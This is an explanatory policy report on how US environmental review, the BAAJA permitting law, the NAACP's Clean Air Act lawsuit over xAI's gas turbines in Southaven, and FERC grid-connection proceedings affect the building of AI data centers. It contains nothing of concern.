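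The Court held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even ones that its decision makes more likely. It also told judges to defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a study. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) takes its title from this approach. The Court added that a flawed study does not always require a judge to cancel the approval.

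For AI, the ruling helps most with the infrastructure around a data center. Officials reviewing a gas pipeline can probably leave out the effects of the wells that supply it, and perhaps those of the data center that burns the gas, if another company is building the data center. An agency that leases land for a data center campus gains less, because the campus is the project it must study. FERC, which approves interstate gas pipelines, has since cited the ruling in changing one of its requirements for environmental analysis (Waters, 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*).

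*Seven County* did not decide when an agency has to do an environmental study at all. A case over a hazardous-waste permit in Guam, argued in October 2026, may settle whether renewing an existing permit requires one.

### Congress goes further

Nearly a year after the order, the America First Policy Institute, which backs the administration, praised its executive actions in *Building Energy Dominance* (June 2026) but wrote that "more fundamental reform" was still necessary.

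The House passed the Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development (SPEED) Act in December 2025 by 221 votes to 196, according to CIO Dive. The bill would have reduced the number of federal actions that need a NEPA review and cut the time to sue from six years to 150 days. CIO Dive quotes a supporter's hope that it would help the country "lead the world in the AI race". Another House bill, the Protect American AI Act, would have limited lawsuits over federal permits for data centers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026) reports that the Judiciary Committee put off a vote on it in March 2026. In *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*, Earthjustice, an environmental law group, credits a coalition it assembled with stopping the bill.

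Congress instead enacted a much broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), written by two Republican and two Democratic senators. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19 and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands* (Groetzinger, 2026). Trump signed it two days later.

More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker run by a group that opposed the act, goes through the text section by section. The main changes to NEPA are these:

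- The agency responsible for a project decides whether it is a "major federal action" that needs a review, and 15 kinds of action never count as one.
- An agency must drop any alternative that doesn't meet the sponsor's goals, and it may ignore research published after the review begins.
- A full review must end within two years and a shorter one within one year.
- Opponents have 150 days to sue and must go straight to a federal appeals court.
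- A court that finds a violation can only send the approval back to the agency, and the approval stays in force while the agency corrects its work.

The last change matters most because it removes the delay that gave opponents leverage. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill* (2026), environmental groups in Utah used NEPA to stop or pause projects such as the Northern Corridor Highway. They can still win a NEPA case, but construction can now continue even if they do. A judge may still halt a project that violates another law, such as the Endangered Species Act.

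Data centers were the bill's main political liability. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports its own poll, in which 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Some supporters claimed the bill would not help data centers at all, which Heatmap News calls untrue. *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026) reports that Senators Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley of Oregon held up a vote on November 18 to try to keep data centers off public lands. The Senate passed the bill the next day.

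The House bill that named AI stalled, while the one that passed had the support of labor unions, fossil fuel companies and renewable developers. Fourteen Democrats in the Senate and 46 in the House voted for it. This only partly fits the fragility argument. Congress did loosen NEPA while AI was a national priority, but many who voted for the bill wanted cheaper electricity or more wind farms. They also made data centers pay for their own grid connections, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026).

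Congress was revising the act within hours. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) describes a follow-up bill that the Senate passed on December 3 and the House planned to vote on around December 8. Among other things, the bill would use the same test to decide when a federally funded project needs a NEPA review and when it needs a historic-preservation review.

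### How much time there is to save

The usually cited average for a full NEPA study, called an environmental impact statement, is 4.5 years. The White House's environmental council calculated it from studies that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. A quarter of them took more than six years, and a few very slow cases raised the average above the median of 3.5 years. In 2023, Congress set limits of two years for a full study and one year for a shorter one, though agencies could extend them, so the old average overstates what a project starting in 2026 should expect.

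Full impact statements are also rare. The same council once estimated that agencies handle about 95 percent of their NEPA decisions with categorical exclusions and less than 1 percent with impact statements. Lawsuits can add to the delay. The Republican majority on the House Natural Resources Committee (2024), arguing for reform, put the average length of lawsuits over impact statements at 4.2 years. That average excludes the many projects that nobody sues over, and builders could often keep building during a lawsuit.

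Most data centers on private land need no NEPA study of the building itself. State and local governments typically decide where data centers go, and no federal permit applies to all of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). The power supply is more likely to need a NEPA study. The report lists 19 examples of energy projects for data centers. Six involve nuclear reactors, hydroelectric dams or an interstate gas pipeline, all of which need federal licenses. The other 13 mostly use gas turbines, solar panels, geothermal wells or fuel cells, and whether they need a federal study depends on the site. The service chose the examples to show a range of energy sources, so they can't be used to estimate what share of projects across the industry need a federal license. But they do suggest that faster NEPA reviews help AI mostly through power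 plants and pipelines.

Even where a data center needs a full study, shortening the study may save little. Suppose the campus from the earlier example, with 36 months for turbines and 48 for the grid connection, also needs an average impact statement of 54 months. If all three run side by side, cutting the study to the two-year limit changes the finishing date as follows:

before: max(54, 36, 48) = 54 months

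after: max(24, 36, 48) = 48 months

The study ends 30 months sooner, but the campus opens only six months sooner. If the grid work can't start until the study ends, the campus also opens 30 months sooner.

### Two projects, step by step

If that campus is on private farmland and has its own gas turbines, its developer starts with the county, which can refuse to rezone the land. Neither Trump's order nor BAAJA takes that power away. The state then decides on an air permit for the turbines, which requires no NEPA study. If the developer can limit the damage to 0.4 acres of protected wetland, it notifies the Corps and uses the nationwide permit. At two acres it needs an individual permit, and the Corps has to study the effects of the fill and consult on any endangered species it might harm. If the turbines need a new branch from an interstate gas pipeline, FERC must review that too, though the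 pipeline company applies for it. Some states, such as California, add their own environmental review. On a good site, federal review of the campus itself may be limited to a notice to the Corps.

At Savannah River, where Amentum is negotiating for a one-gigawatt data center, the reviews are mostly federal. The lease needs a NEPA review, and the campus and its power plants are too large for a typical exclusion. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected species, has long lived at the site, so wildlife officials will probably have a say. The project also faces much the same historic-preservation, contamination and state air-permit reviews as the Energy Department's other sites. The nuclear plant that Amentum plans to add later will probably need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and another environmental study.

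Amentum faces many more federal reviews than the developer on farmland, but since December 3 the NEPA reviews have posed much less risk to its project. If opponents sue over the lease within 150 days and prove that the department ignored the turbines' pollution, the department must improve its study while Amentum keeps building. A developer that moved to federal land used to trade the risk of a county's refusal for the risk of a court order under NEPA. BAAJA has largely removed that second risk, so it makes federal land more attractive than the executive order alone could.

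### The case for speed

Supporters argue that slow review wastes investment the country needs. When BAAJA passed, Jarrod Agen, who directs the White House's energy council, claimed it would release $1.5 trillion in energy projects delayed by bureaucracy. That is a political estimate, and some of those projects also lack customers or equipment. John Ruple, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Salt Lake Tribune that the act "treats symptoms without understanding their cause". Critics who share his view point to staff shortages at the agencies. A two-year deadline doesn't add biologists to an understaffed office, though it may force managers to move staff to their highest priorities.

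The other main argument for faster review is rivalry with China. The Congressional Research Service notes that American developers may build in other countries if they cannot get enough power at home. But this rivalry justifies faster review only for projects held up mainly by federal review rather than by a shortage of turbines or transformers. Long transmission lines in the West are the best example. The SunZia line, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to get federal approval, although a dispute with the military over the route caused part of that delay.

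### The case against it

Critics fear that people near the new plants will breathe the pollution and get little in return. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's brief on the order (2025) warns that Black communities, which already live with more industrial pollution, may not receive better services or infrastructure. Defenders can answer that NEPA never set emission limits and that the Clean Air Act still does. This answer is weaker for the order than for BAAJA's NEPA provisions, because Trump also used the order to tell the EPA to ease air rules.

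Climate groups disagree about the total effect. C2ES Action (2026), which campaigns for clean energy, cites modeling it commissioned in which BAAJA cuts carbon dioxide emissions from power plants, because new transmission lines would help wind and solar farms too. Environmental lawyer David Bookbinder replies in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that the gain is small, citing a Rhodium Group analysis whose middle case has the power sector's greenhouse gas emissions only 3 percent lower in 2040.

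The loss of public voice is a harder objection to answer. Bookbinder predicts that an agency could get away with a two-page impact statement for a coal plant, since at worst a judge would ask for more work. Sambhav Sankar of Earthjustice argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (2026) that the law will be virtually impossible to enforce against officials who act in bad faith. Supporters reply that people can still comment and sue, and even Bookbinder thinks 150 days gives anyone who took part in the review enough time to sue. A resident near a private site can also speak at the zoning hearing. Near a federal site, where the county may have no say, the NEPA comment period may be the only formal chance to object, and officials now have much less to fear from ignoring the comments.

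BAAJA also makes the results harder to reverse. Once a private project has all its federal permits, an agency can't revoke or materially change any permit in force on or after November 6, 2026, except in six situations such as fraud or a serious violation by the holder. If a court finds that officials interfered in bad faith, the government must pay the company 25 to 50 percent of its development and construction costs. These rules would protect a data center's permits from a later president who wanted to slow AI, just as they protect a wind farm from a president who dislikes wind power. Trump's treatment of permitted offshore projects showed that wind farms might need that protection.

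## The pollution lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of his rocket company SpaceX, installed gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, a data center across the state line in Memphis. Its legal trouble there came from never obtaining an air permit, not from a NEPA study. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued under the Clean Air Act to stop xAI from running the turbines. The Justice Department then asked the judge to end the case because the federal government did not want the law enforced against xAI.

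### A power plant on trailers

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit. Officials considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. According to the NAACP's complaint, as summarized in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), xAI installed turbines between August and December 2025. By April it had at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts each.

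The plaintiffs deny that any part of the plant is mobile. According to their filing, described in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026), each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long. A federal definition quoted in Our Tupelo's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits* supports them. Under it, a turbine is stationary if it is not "self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", even if it sits on a vehicle for portability. The Southaven turbines generate power while parked. xAI's more sympathetic argument was that it had relied on the state permitting agency's answer.

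xAI had also run more than 30 turbines in Memphis without a permit for over a year before it received one in July 2025, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. In Southaven, it obtained a permit for 41 permanent turbines in March 2026 but kept running the trailer-mounted ones without permits.

The permitted plant should be much cleaner. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that xAI estimated in its application that the 41 permanent turbines, running continuously, could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year. The NAACP's lawyers estimate in Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI* that the unpermitted plant could emit more than 5,300 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, plus 433 tons of fine particles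 and 47 tons of formaldehyde. The comparison is rough because these are opposing sides' estimates of potential emissions. But it suggests that the permit rules mainly affect how dirty the data center's power is, since xAI could run the same computers on either set of turbines.

### Why the counts differ

News reports give different numbers of turbines because xAI kept adding them during the dispute.

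| Time in 2026 | Turbines without air permits | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| April | At least 27 | The NAACP's complaint |
| May 2 | 46 | The state agency, which said xAI had added 19 since March 25 |
| Mid-May | 57 | The NAACP's June 12 filing |
| June | 59 | The NAACP's lawyers |
| End of July | 69 | Reports on a state order to retire them |

Counts of 57 and 59 turbines appeared within days of each other in June. *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* reports that the NAACP counted 57 in place by mid-May and said xAI planned two more. Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Advocates Condemn DOJ's xAI Intervention* gives the total as 59 and says the NAACP asked to add the new turbines to its suit. *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant* (Hardiman, 2026) gives a count of 69. xAI therefore more than doubled the number of unpermitted turbines after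 the NAACP accused it of breaking the law.

### What the NAACP wanted

Before suing over a breach of the Clean Air Act's emission limits, a group must give the polluter, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice so that officials can act first. The NAACP sent its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) on February 13. Neither the EPA nor Mississippi took xAI to court, and the NAACP sued on April 14, exactly 60 days later.

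The lawsuit accused xAI of breaking three sets of rules: Mississippi's EPA-approved air plan; a federal program that requires permits for large new sources of pollution in areas with acceptable air; and federal limits on toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde. It asked the court to shut the turbines down until xAI had the required permits and pollution controls. It also sought penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury.

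The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the judge counts violations. For one year, the maximum would be:

one continuing violation: 365 × $124,426 = about $45 million

27 turbines counted separately: 27 × 365 × $124,426 = about $1.2 billion

Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, put xAI's investment in the state's data centers at $20 billion, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. The smaller penalty is about 0.2 percent of that and the larger about 6 percent, and a judge may impose less than the maximum. A shutdown order was the greater threat. The NAACP asked for one that would apply while the case continued, in its May 6 *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The judge scheduled a hearing for August 24.

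### The government's theory

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and dismiss it "with prejudice", which would have stopped the NAACP from bringing the same claims again. The legal argument in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) has five steps:

1. The Clean Air Act gives the government a right to intervene in a citizen suit at any time, so the judge must let it in.
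2. A party that intervenes by right has the same status as one that was there from the start. The government is therefore a plaintiff, with a plaintiff's powers.
3. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff dismiss a case without the judge's approval until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment. xAI had done neither.
4. Congress made the government the main enforcer of the act, so its decision to dismiss overrides the NAACP's wish to continue.
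5. Article II of the Constitution gives the president the power to execute the laws, including the discretion not to enforce them in a particular case. If private parties could seek federal penalties over the president's objection, the act might be unconstitutional, so judges should adopt the reading that avoids the problem.

The department's argument depends mostly on the fourth step. A plaintiff ordinarily uses Rule 41 to drop its own claims, but here the government wanted to drop someone else's. The department relied on *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), a water pollution case in which the Supreme Court said that citizen suits should supplement government enforcement, not supplant it. The justices worried that the EPA might order a polluter to comply and agree not to seek penalties, and a private group might then seek them anyway. The polluter in that example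 still has to comply, whereas the EPA had not ordered xAI to do anything.

The constitutional argument has more support among judges. In a dissent in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), Justice Antonin Scalia objected that a group seeking penalties for the Treasury becomes "a self-appointed mini-EPA". The majority held that such penalties can help the plaintiffs by deterring future pollution. The department accepted that this ruling bound the trial judge but kept the right to challenge it on appeal. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Mississippi, split over the question in a 2024 case against ExxonMobil. Eight judges saw a risk that citizen suits would usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Seven disagreed, partly because the federal government supported that suit. It does not support the suit against xAI. The department may therefore have aimed its argument at the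 appeals court as much as at the trial judge.

It also drew an analogy to *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a case under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue someone for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. The Supreme Court held that the government could join such a suit late and dismiss it over the private party's objection. Coleman identifies two differences. Unlike the Clean Air Act, the False Claims Act expressly lets the government dismiss a private suit. A person suing under the False Claims Act also doesn't need to have been harmed personally, whereas the NAACP must show a concrete injury. Letting the government drop a claim that belongs to it is much easier to justify than letting it drop a claim about air pollution that affects other people.

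### Where national security came in

The department attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He wrote that Grok is one of only three AI models fit for critical operations on both secret and top secret networks. He also said it helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

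This is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it needs these particular turbines. In the passages the department quotes, Stanley warns that a shortage of energy or reserve computing power could prevent the military from deploying and upgrading its version of Grok in future operations. He counts two other models that can do critical work on the same classified networks, but says the military's version of Grok has features that no other leading model offers.

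The department's legal theory did not depend on the declaration. It told the judge that its reasons for dismissal should not affect her decision, because courts cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. If that is right, officials could just as easily end a citizen suit unrelated to AI, such as one against a paper mill. The department's brief names similar provisions in the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and two laws on hazardous waste. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls the argument novel and says it could give the government a powerful new tool for limiting such suits.

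Opponents see a risk of corruption, because a company could do political favors in return for protection. ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026) notes that Musk spent more on Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor. His spending does not prove that the motion was politically motivated, but judges would need to examine the government's reasons to tell a security decision from a favor.

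### Why the usual method did not fit

The government usually stops a citizen suit by showing that officials are "diligently prosecuting" the violation, but neither the EPA nor Mississippi had taken xAI to court. Mississippi's officials believed xAI needed no permit, and Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines* reports that the state called the NAACP's suit a threat to its power to regulate its own environment. To stop the suit through diligent prosecution, the EPA would have had to sue the company the administration was trying to protect.

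The Justice Department also made another constitutional argument. It said that if the government can stop a private suit only by filing its own, then Congress is forcing the president to prosecute someone he has decided to leave alone.

As a middle course, the EPA could have sued xAI and settled quickly for a modest fine and a timetable for installing pollution controls. The department itself pointed out that courts don't require the government to be very aggressive in such cases, and it cited one in which a later EPA settlement blocked claims that citizens had already filed. The NAACP would probably have called such a settlement a sham, but this approach had far more precedent behind it than the department's theory and would have committed xAI to cleaning up its plant. The department said any penalty or shutdown order would harm the public interest.

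### The exemptions that Congress wrote

The Clean Air Act already lets the president waive some of its requirements for national security and has a separate procedure for energy emergencies.

| Provision | What the government can excuse | Conditions | Obstacle in xAI's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 112(i)(4) | A stationary source, from limits on hazardous pollutants | The president must find that the technology to comply is unavailable and that national security favors the exemption. It lasts up to two years and he can renew it. He must report it to Congress. | It would leave the NAACP's other permit claims intact |
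| Section 118(b) | A federal agency's own source, from many of the act's requirements | The president must find the exemption to be in the country's "paramount interest". It lasts up to a year and he can renew it. | xAI owns the turbines |
| Section 110(f) | A fuel-burning stationary source, from parts of the state's air plan | After a public hearing, the governor asks the president to find that an energy emergency exists, then suspends the rules for up to four months. | xAI needed the turbines for much longer |

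The department's brief relies on none of these provisions and does not explain why. Trump was willing to use such powers. In 2025 he used section 112(i)(4) to exempt dozens of coal plants from stricter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants.

The more likely explanation is that the exemptions don't suit xAI's case. To use section 112(i)(4), Trump would have had to find that pollution controls for the turbines were unavailable, which is hard to believe for such a common type of machine. He would also have had to treat the turbines as a stationary source, while xAI's defense was that they were mobile. Section 110(f) would also require treating them as stationary, and the governor would have to find a local emergency involving high unemployment or a loss of energy for homes. Section 118(b) might cover a power plant that the Army owned and ran on one of its bases, but it does not cover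 a contractor's private plant merely because the military uses what the contractor makes.

Each exemption also requires a specific finding by the president, and each expires. The department claimed a power with no such limits. A judge could reasonably doubt that Congress wrote these limited exemptions and also gave the government an unlimited one without mentioning it. The department could answer that an exemption changes what the law requires of a company, whereas a dismissal only stops one lawsuit. That would make little practical difference to people in Southaven, since neither the state nor the EPA was enforcing the permit rules against xAI.

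### The rulings

The government first had to correct a mistake in its motion to intervene, which the Justice Department had filed without the EPA administrator. The Clean Air Act gives the administrator the right to intervene, as the NAACP pointed out. The day after the filing, the EPA was still telling reporters that it was not a party to the dispute. The administrator, Lee Zeldin, added his name to the motion in July, according to E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*.

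In August Judge Debra Brown told the parties in a telephone conference that she intended to deny the dismissal. On September 18, before she issued a written decision, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, calling the lack of a ruling a "constructive denial", according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The appeals court refused to pause the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI also asked the Fifth Circuit for a pause and told it that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

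On October 19, Brown let the EPA administrator join the case but held that he could not end it. Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, quotes her reasoning that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the act. Under the act, officials could stop such a suit only by suing the polluter themselves. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, adds that Brown called the national-security rationale irrelevant to the motion and the September appeal premature.

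The history of the act also helped the NAACP somewhat. In 1990 Congress considered and rejected an amendment that would have let the EPA administrator take over a citizen's claim for penalties and end it. Brown gave this little weight, saying it showed at most that some members of that Congress believed the administrator lacked that power.

Brown gave the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part. That day it filed a claim against the NAACP, asking her to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". It sought legal costs but no damages. The claim largely repeats the argument she had just rejected, but it may help the government appeal. A party can usually appeal at once if a judge refuses to let it intervene, but Brown had let the administrator intervene, so there was no refusal to appeal. A ruling on the government's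 own claim could give it a decision to appeal.

xAI lost its own motion to dismiss on October 30. Brown held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view that no permit was necessary, but said that the view did not bind her. In Coleman's terms, the company had secured one approval and a different institution could still refuse. Reliance on the state may yet reduce any penalty, because the act tells judges to consider a violator's good faith.

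Brown also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional. She reasoned that the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves and so do not exercise the president's power. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but her ruling on mobile sources removes one of the state's two grounds for the exemption. The other was that the turbines were temporary, a claim the state itself had weakened.

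### The turbines kept running

On July 30 Mississippi and xAI agreed on a schedule for retiring the trailer-mounted turbines. Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reports that 13 of them may run past the exemption's 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months. xAI had asked for more time because suppliers were late with the 41 permanent turbines. It already had the air permit for those, so late equipment was now the main constraint on the cleaner plant. Benzinga's *SpaceXAI Agrees To Pull Temporary Turbines Near Memphis* (2026) reports that removals could begin in August 2026 and that xAI would have all the mobile turbines off the site by July 2027. In October the state still maintained that the turbines were operating within its rules.

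No court had ordered xAI to shut off the turbines by the end of October. On October 24, more than five months after the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, Brown had not ruled on the request, and her decision six days later was about whether the suit could continue. Unless she has granted the injunction since, as of December 2026 the NAACP's suit is continuing, the trial court has rejected the government's claim that it can end the suit, and xAI may keep running turbines under the state's schedule.

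National security could matter more to the injunction than it did to the dismissal. A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction must weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar, which environmental groups said injured whales, largely because it gave great weight to the Navy's need for realistic training. Stanley's declaration would be relevant here for the same reason. xAI's case is less direct, since the Navy was defending its own exercises and xAI is defending a supplier's power source. Brown could also choose a compromise, such as limiting how many turbines run or requiring pollution controls by a certain date.

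Delay helps xAI because it needs the mobile turbines only until its permanent plant is ready. If the suit lasts until July 2027, there will be no mobile turbines left to shut down. The NAACP could still seek penalties for past violations, and xAI may have to pay a fine, perhaps a large one, but the pollution will already have happened and the data center, Colossus 2, may never have lost power. It is hard to say how much of the delay the Justice Department caused, because xAI filed its own motions and the court had its own schedule. Mississippi has probably helped xAI more than the federal government has, by declining to require permits in 2025 and then extending the deadline in 2026.

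## Federal rules for connecting data centers to the grid

A data center that buys its power from a utility avoids the Clean Air Act dispute that xAI's on-site turbines caused, but it may wait years for a connection. The Trump administration has tried to shorten that wait through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the commission to consider taking charge of how large customers connect to the interstate grid. FERC agreed that the problem was urgent, but instead of writing a national rule, it ordered the grid operators to defend or rewrite their own. As of early December 2026, FERC had not ruled on the operators' main proposals.

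### From request to connection

A developer that wants grid power starts with the local utility, which in PJM's territory usually also owns the nearby transmission lines. The utility's engineers study whether the lines and substations can carry the new load and, if not, list the upgrades needed. PJM checks that the upgrades won't harm the wider system, and the utility builds them. The data center then buys electricity on state-approved terms.

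The grid operator PJM has no queue for large loads and relies on utilities to tell it how much demand to expect, according to *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) on its news site, PJM Inside Lines. A developer can ask several utilities about the same project, so one data center may inflate more than one forecast. Power plant developers, by contrast, join a queue that PJM runs under FERC's rules, and they pay for upgrades the grid would not need without their plants.

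The cost of upgrades for a data center often goes into the utility's general transmission rate instead. Suppose a utility needs $500 million a year for its transmission system and its customers' peak demand is 10,000 megawatts, so it charges $50,000 per megawatt. A developer asks for 1,000 megawatts, and the utility builds upgrades that cost another $60 million a year. The new rate depends on whether the data center opens:

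it opens: $560 million / 11,000 MW = about $50,900 per MW

it never opens: $560 million / 10,000 MW = $56,000 per MW

Existing customers pay about 2 percent more in the first case and 12 percent more in the second. If the upgrades had cost only $40 million a year, the data center's arrival would have lowered everyone's rate to about $49,100. A large new customer can therefore raise or lower other customers' rates, depending on what it costs to connect and whether it arrives.

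Engineers also have good reason to study data centers closely. On July 22, 2026, about 3,900 megawatts of large loads in PJM switched to backup generators in response to routine events on the transmission system, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). The sudden drop in demand caused worrying voltage fluctuations, which PJM and the utilities had to manage. A study that skipped this behavior would be faster but would leave the grid less reliable.

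States have traditionally governed these connections because data centers are retail customers, and the Federal Power Act of 1935 left retail sales to the states. For decades this caused few disputes over new customers, since even a big factory rarely changed the flows on the interstate system. But FERC standardized how power plants connect in 2003, reasoning that connecting a plant is part of transmission service. Wright wanted FERC to apply the same reasoning to customers.

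### The energy secretary's proposal

Section 403 of the 1977 law that created the Energy Department lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC and set a reasonable deadline for a decision. The commissioners must consider the proposal, but they can reject it. In January 2018, all five commissioners, four of them appointed by Trump, rejected a proposal from his first energy secretary, Rick Perry, to pay coal and nuclear plants extra for keeping fuel on site.

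Wright used the same section on October 23, 2025, and asked for final action by April 30, 2026. He sent FERC an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a document that puts ideas out for comment before an agency drafts a rule. The commission opened docket RM26-4 for it. The main ideas, as FERC and a presentation by PJM (2025) summarize them, were these:

- The rules would cover loads above 20 megawatts, including those that share a site with a power plant.
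- Customers that agree to cut their usage when the grid is strained would move through the studies faster, perhaps in 60 days.
- Large loads would pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, and might get some of it back over time.
- If an existing power plant wanted to leave the grid partly to serve a customer next door, officials would first assess the effect on reliability.
- Utilities serving large loads would pay for the services that keep the grid stable according to the customer's peak demand, even if it had a power plant on site.

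According to the National Law Review, Wright also proposed that FERC assert jurisdiction over every large load that connects to the interstate transmission system. He relied on the precedent for power plants. If connecting a 500-megawatt plant to a line is part of transmission service, connecting a 500-megawatt customer to the same line seems to be too.

State regulators answered that a data center of any size is a retail customer, and that Congress left retail service to the states. A state commission that approves the terms of service can demand a deposit or a minimum monthly payment before the utility builds anything, and a federal timetable that entitled the customer to connect could weaken that power. The 20-megawatt threshold would also have covered many ordinary factories, and New Mexico's utility commission and a Nebraska state board suggested 50 megawatts instead.

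Yet some states needed help that only FERC could give. Kansas had made large loads pay a minimum amount toward transmission, but its commission said this could not protect Kansans from the cost of regional lines built for data centers that never open. In February 2026 the head of Iowa's utility board told FERC that states can't charge a cost to the customer that caused it unless grid operators reveal the cause. These states wanted better federal information and fairer transmission rates, which FERC could provide without taking over how data centers connect to the grid.

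PJM (2025) doubted that federal control would be faster. Its comments on the proposal warned that a centralized process would bring its own costs and delays, which were "likely to frustrate" the goal of speed, and cited the existing process for power plants as an example. PJM had an interest in not taking on another queue, but the difficulty was real. The utilities own the equipment and know it best, so a central office would still have needed their engineers.

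### Data centers beside power plants

Before Wright made his proposal, FERC was already considering co-location, in which a data center takes power directly from a neighboring plant. Such a data center may need the grid only as a backup. PJM's tariff, the rates and conditions it files with FERC, did not make clear what service these data centers had to buy. In February 2025 the commission ordered PJM to justify the tariff or change it.

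On December 18, 2025, FERC found the tariff unjust and unreasonable, the legal finding it must make before it can impose a replacement. In its summary of the order, FERC lists four kinds of transmission service that the utility or other company buying service for the data center can choose:

| Service | What the data center can draw from the grid |
|---|---|
| Network service | Enough for its entire load |
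| Interim non-firm service | Whatever the grid can spare until the upgrades for network service are complete |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed number of megawatts, with the same priority as other firm customers |
| Non-firm contract demand | A fixed number of megawatts, which PJM can cut when the grid is strained |

Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt data center that sits beside 900 megawatts of generation and buys only 100 megawatts of firm service. At a hypothetical rate of $50,000 per megawatt, it would pay $5 million a year for transmission instead of $50 million. In return, it must install equipment that limits how much power it draws from the grid. If the power plant fails, the data center has to shut down most of its computers or start its backup generators.

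Co-location adds to the region's supply only if the plant is new. When an existing nuclear plant diverts 900 megawatts to a data center, PJM's other customers need to get that power elsewhere. FERC therefore also told PJM to report on how it would connect new plants faster.

According to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), FERC ruled on June 18, 2026, on requests to reconsider the order. It changed parts of the ruling and set many of the terms of the new services. On co-location, FERC has gone beyond asking for ideas and ordered PJM to change its tariff. But it had started that case eight months before Wright wrote to it, and it declined to decide whether it has jurisdiction over connecting the data center itself.

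### Six orders instead of one rule

Two weeks before Wright's April deadline, FERC announced that it agreed with him about the urgency but would act by June instead. On June 18 it sent show cause orders to all six grid operators under its jurisdiction: PJM, the Midcontinent operator MISO, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), and the operators for California, New York and New England. Utilities in regions without a grid operator, including much of the Southeast, received no order.

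The orders "do not change any tariff", according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act, FERC can replace a tariff once it finds the existing one unjust and unreasonable, but in June it made only a preliminary finding. An operator can also propose its own changes under Section 205. FERC must accept these if they are just and reasonable, even if the commissioners would prefer something else. FERC strongly encouraged the operators to propose their own changes.

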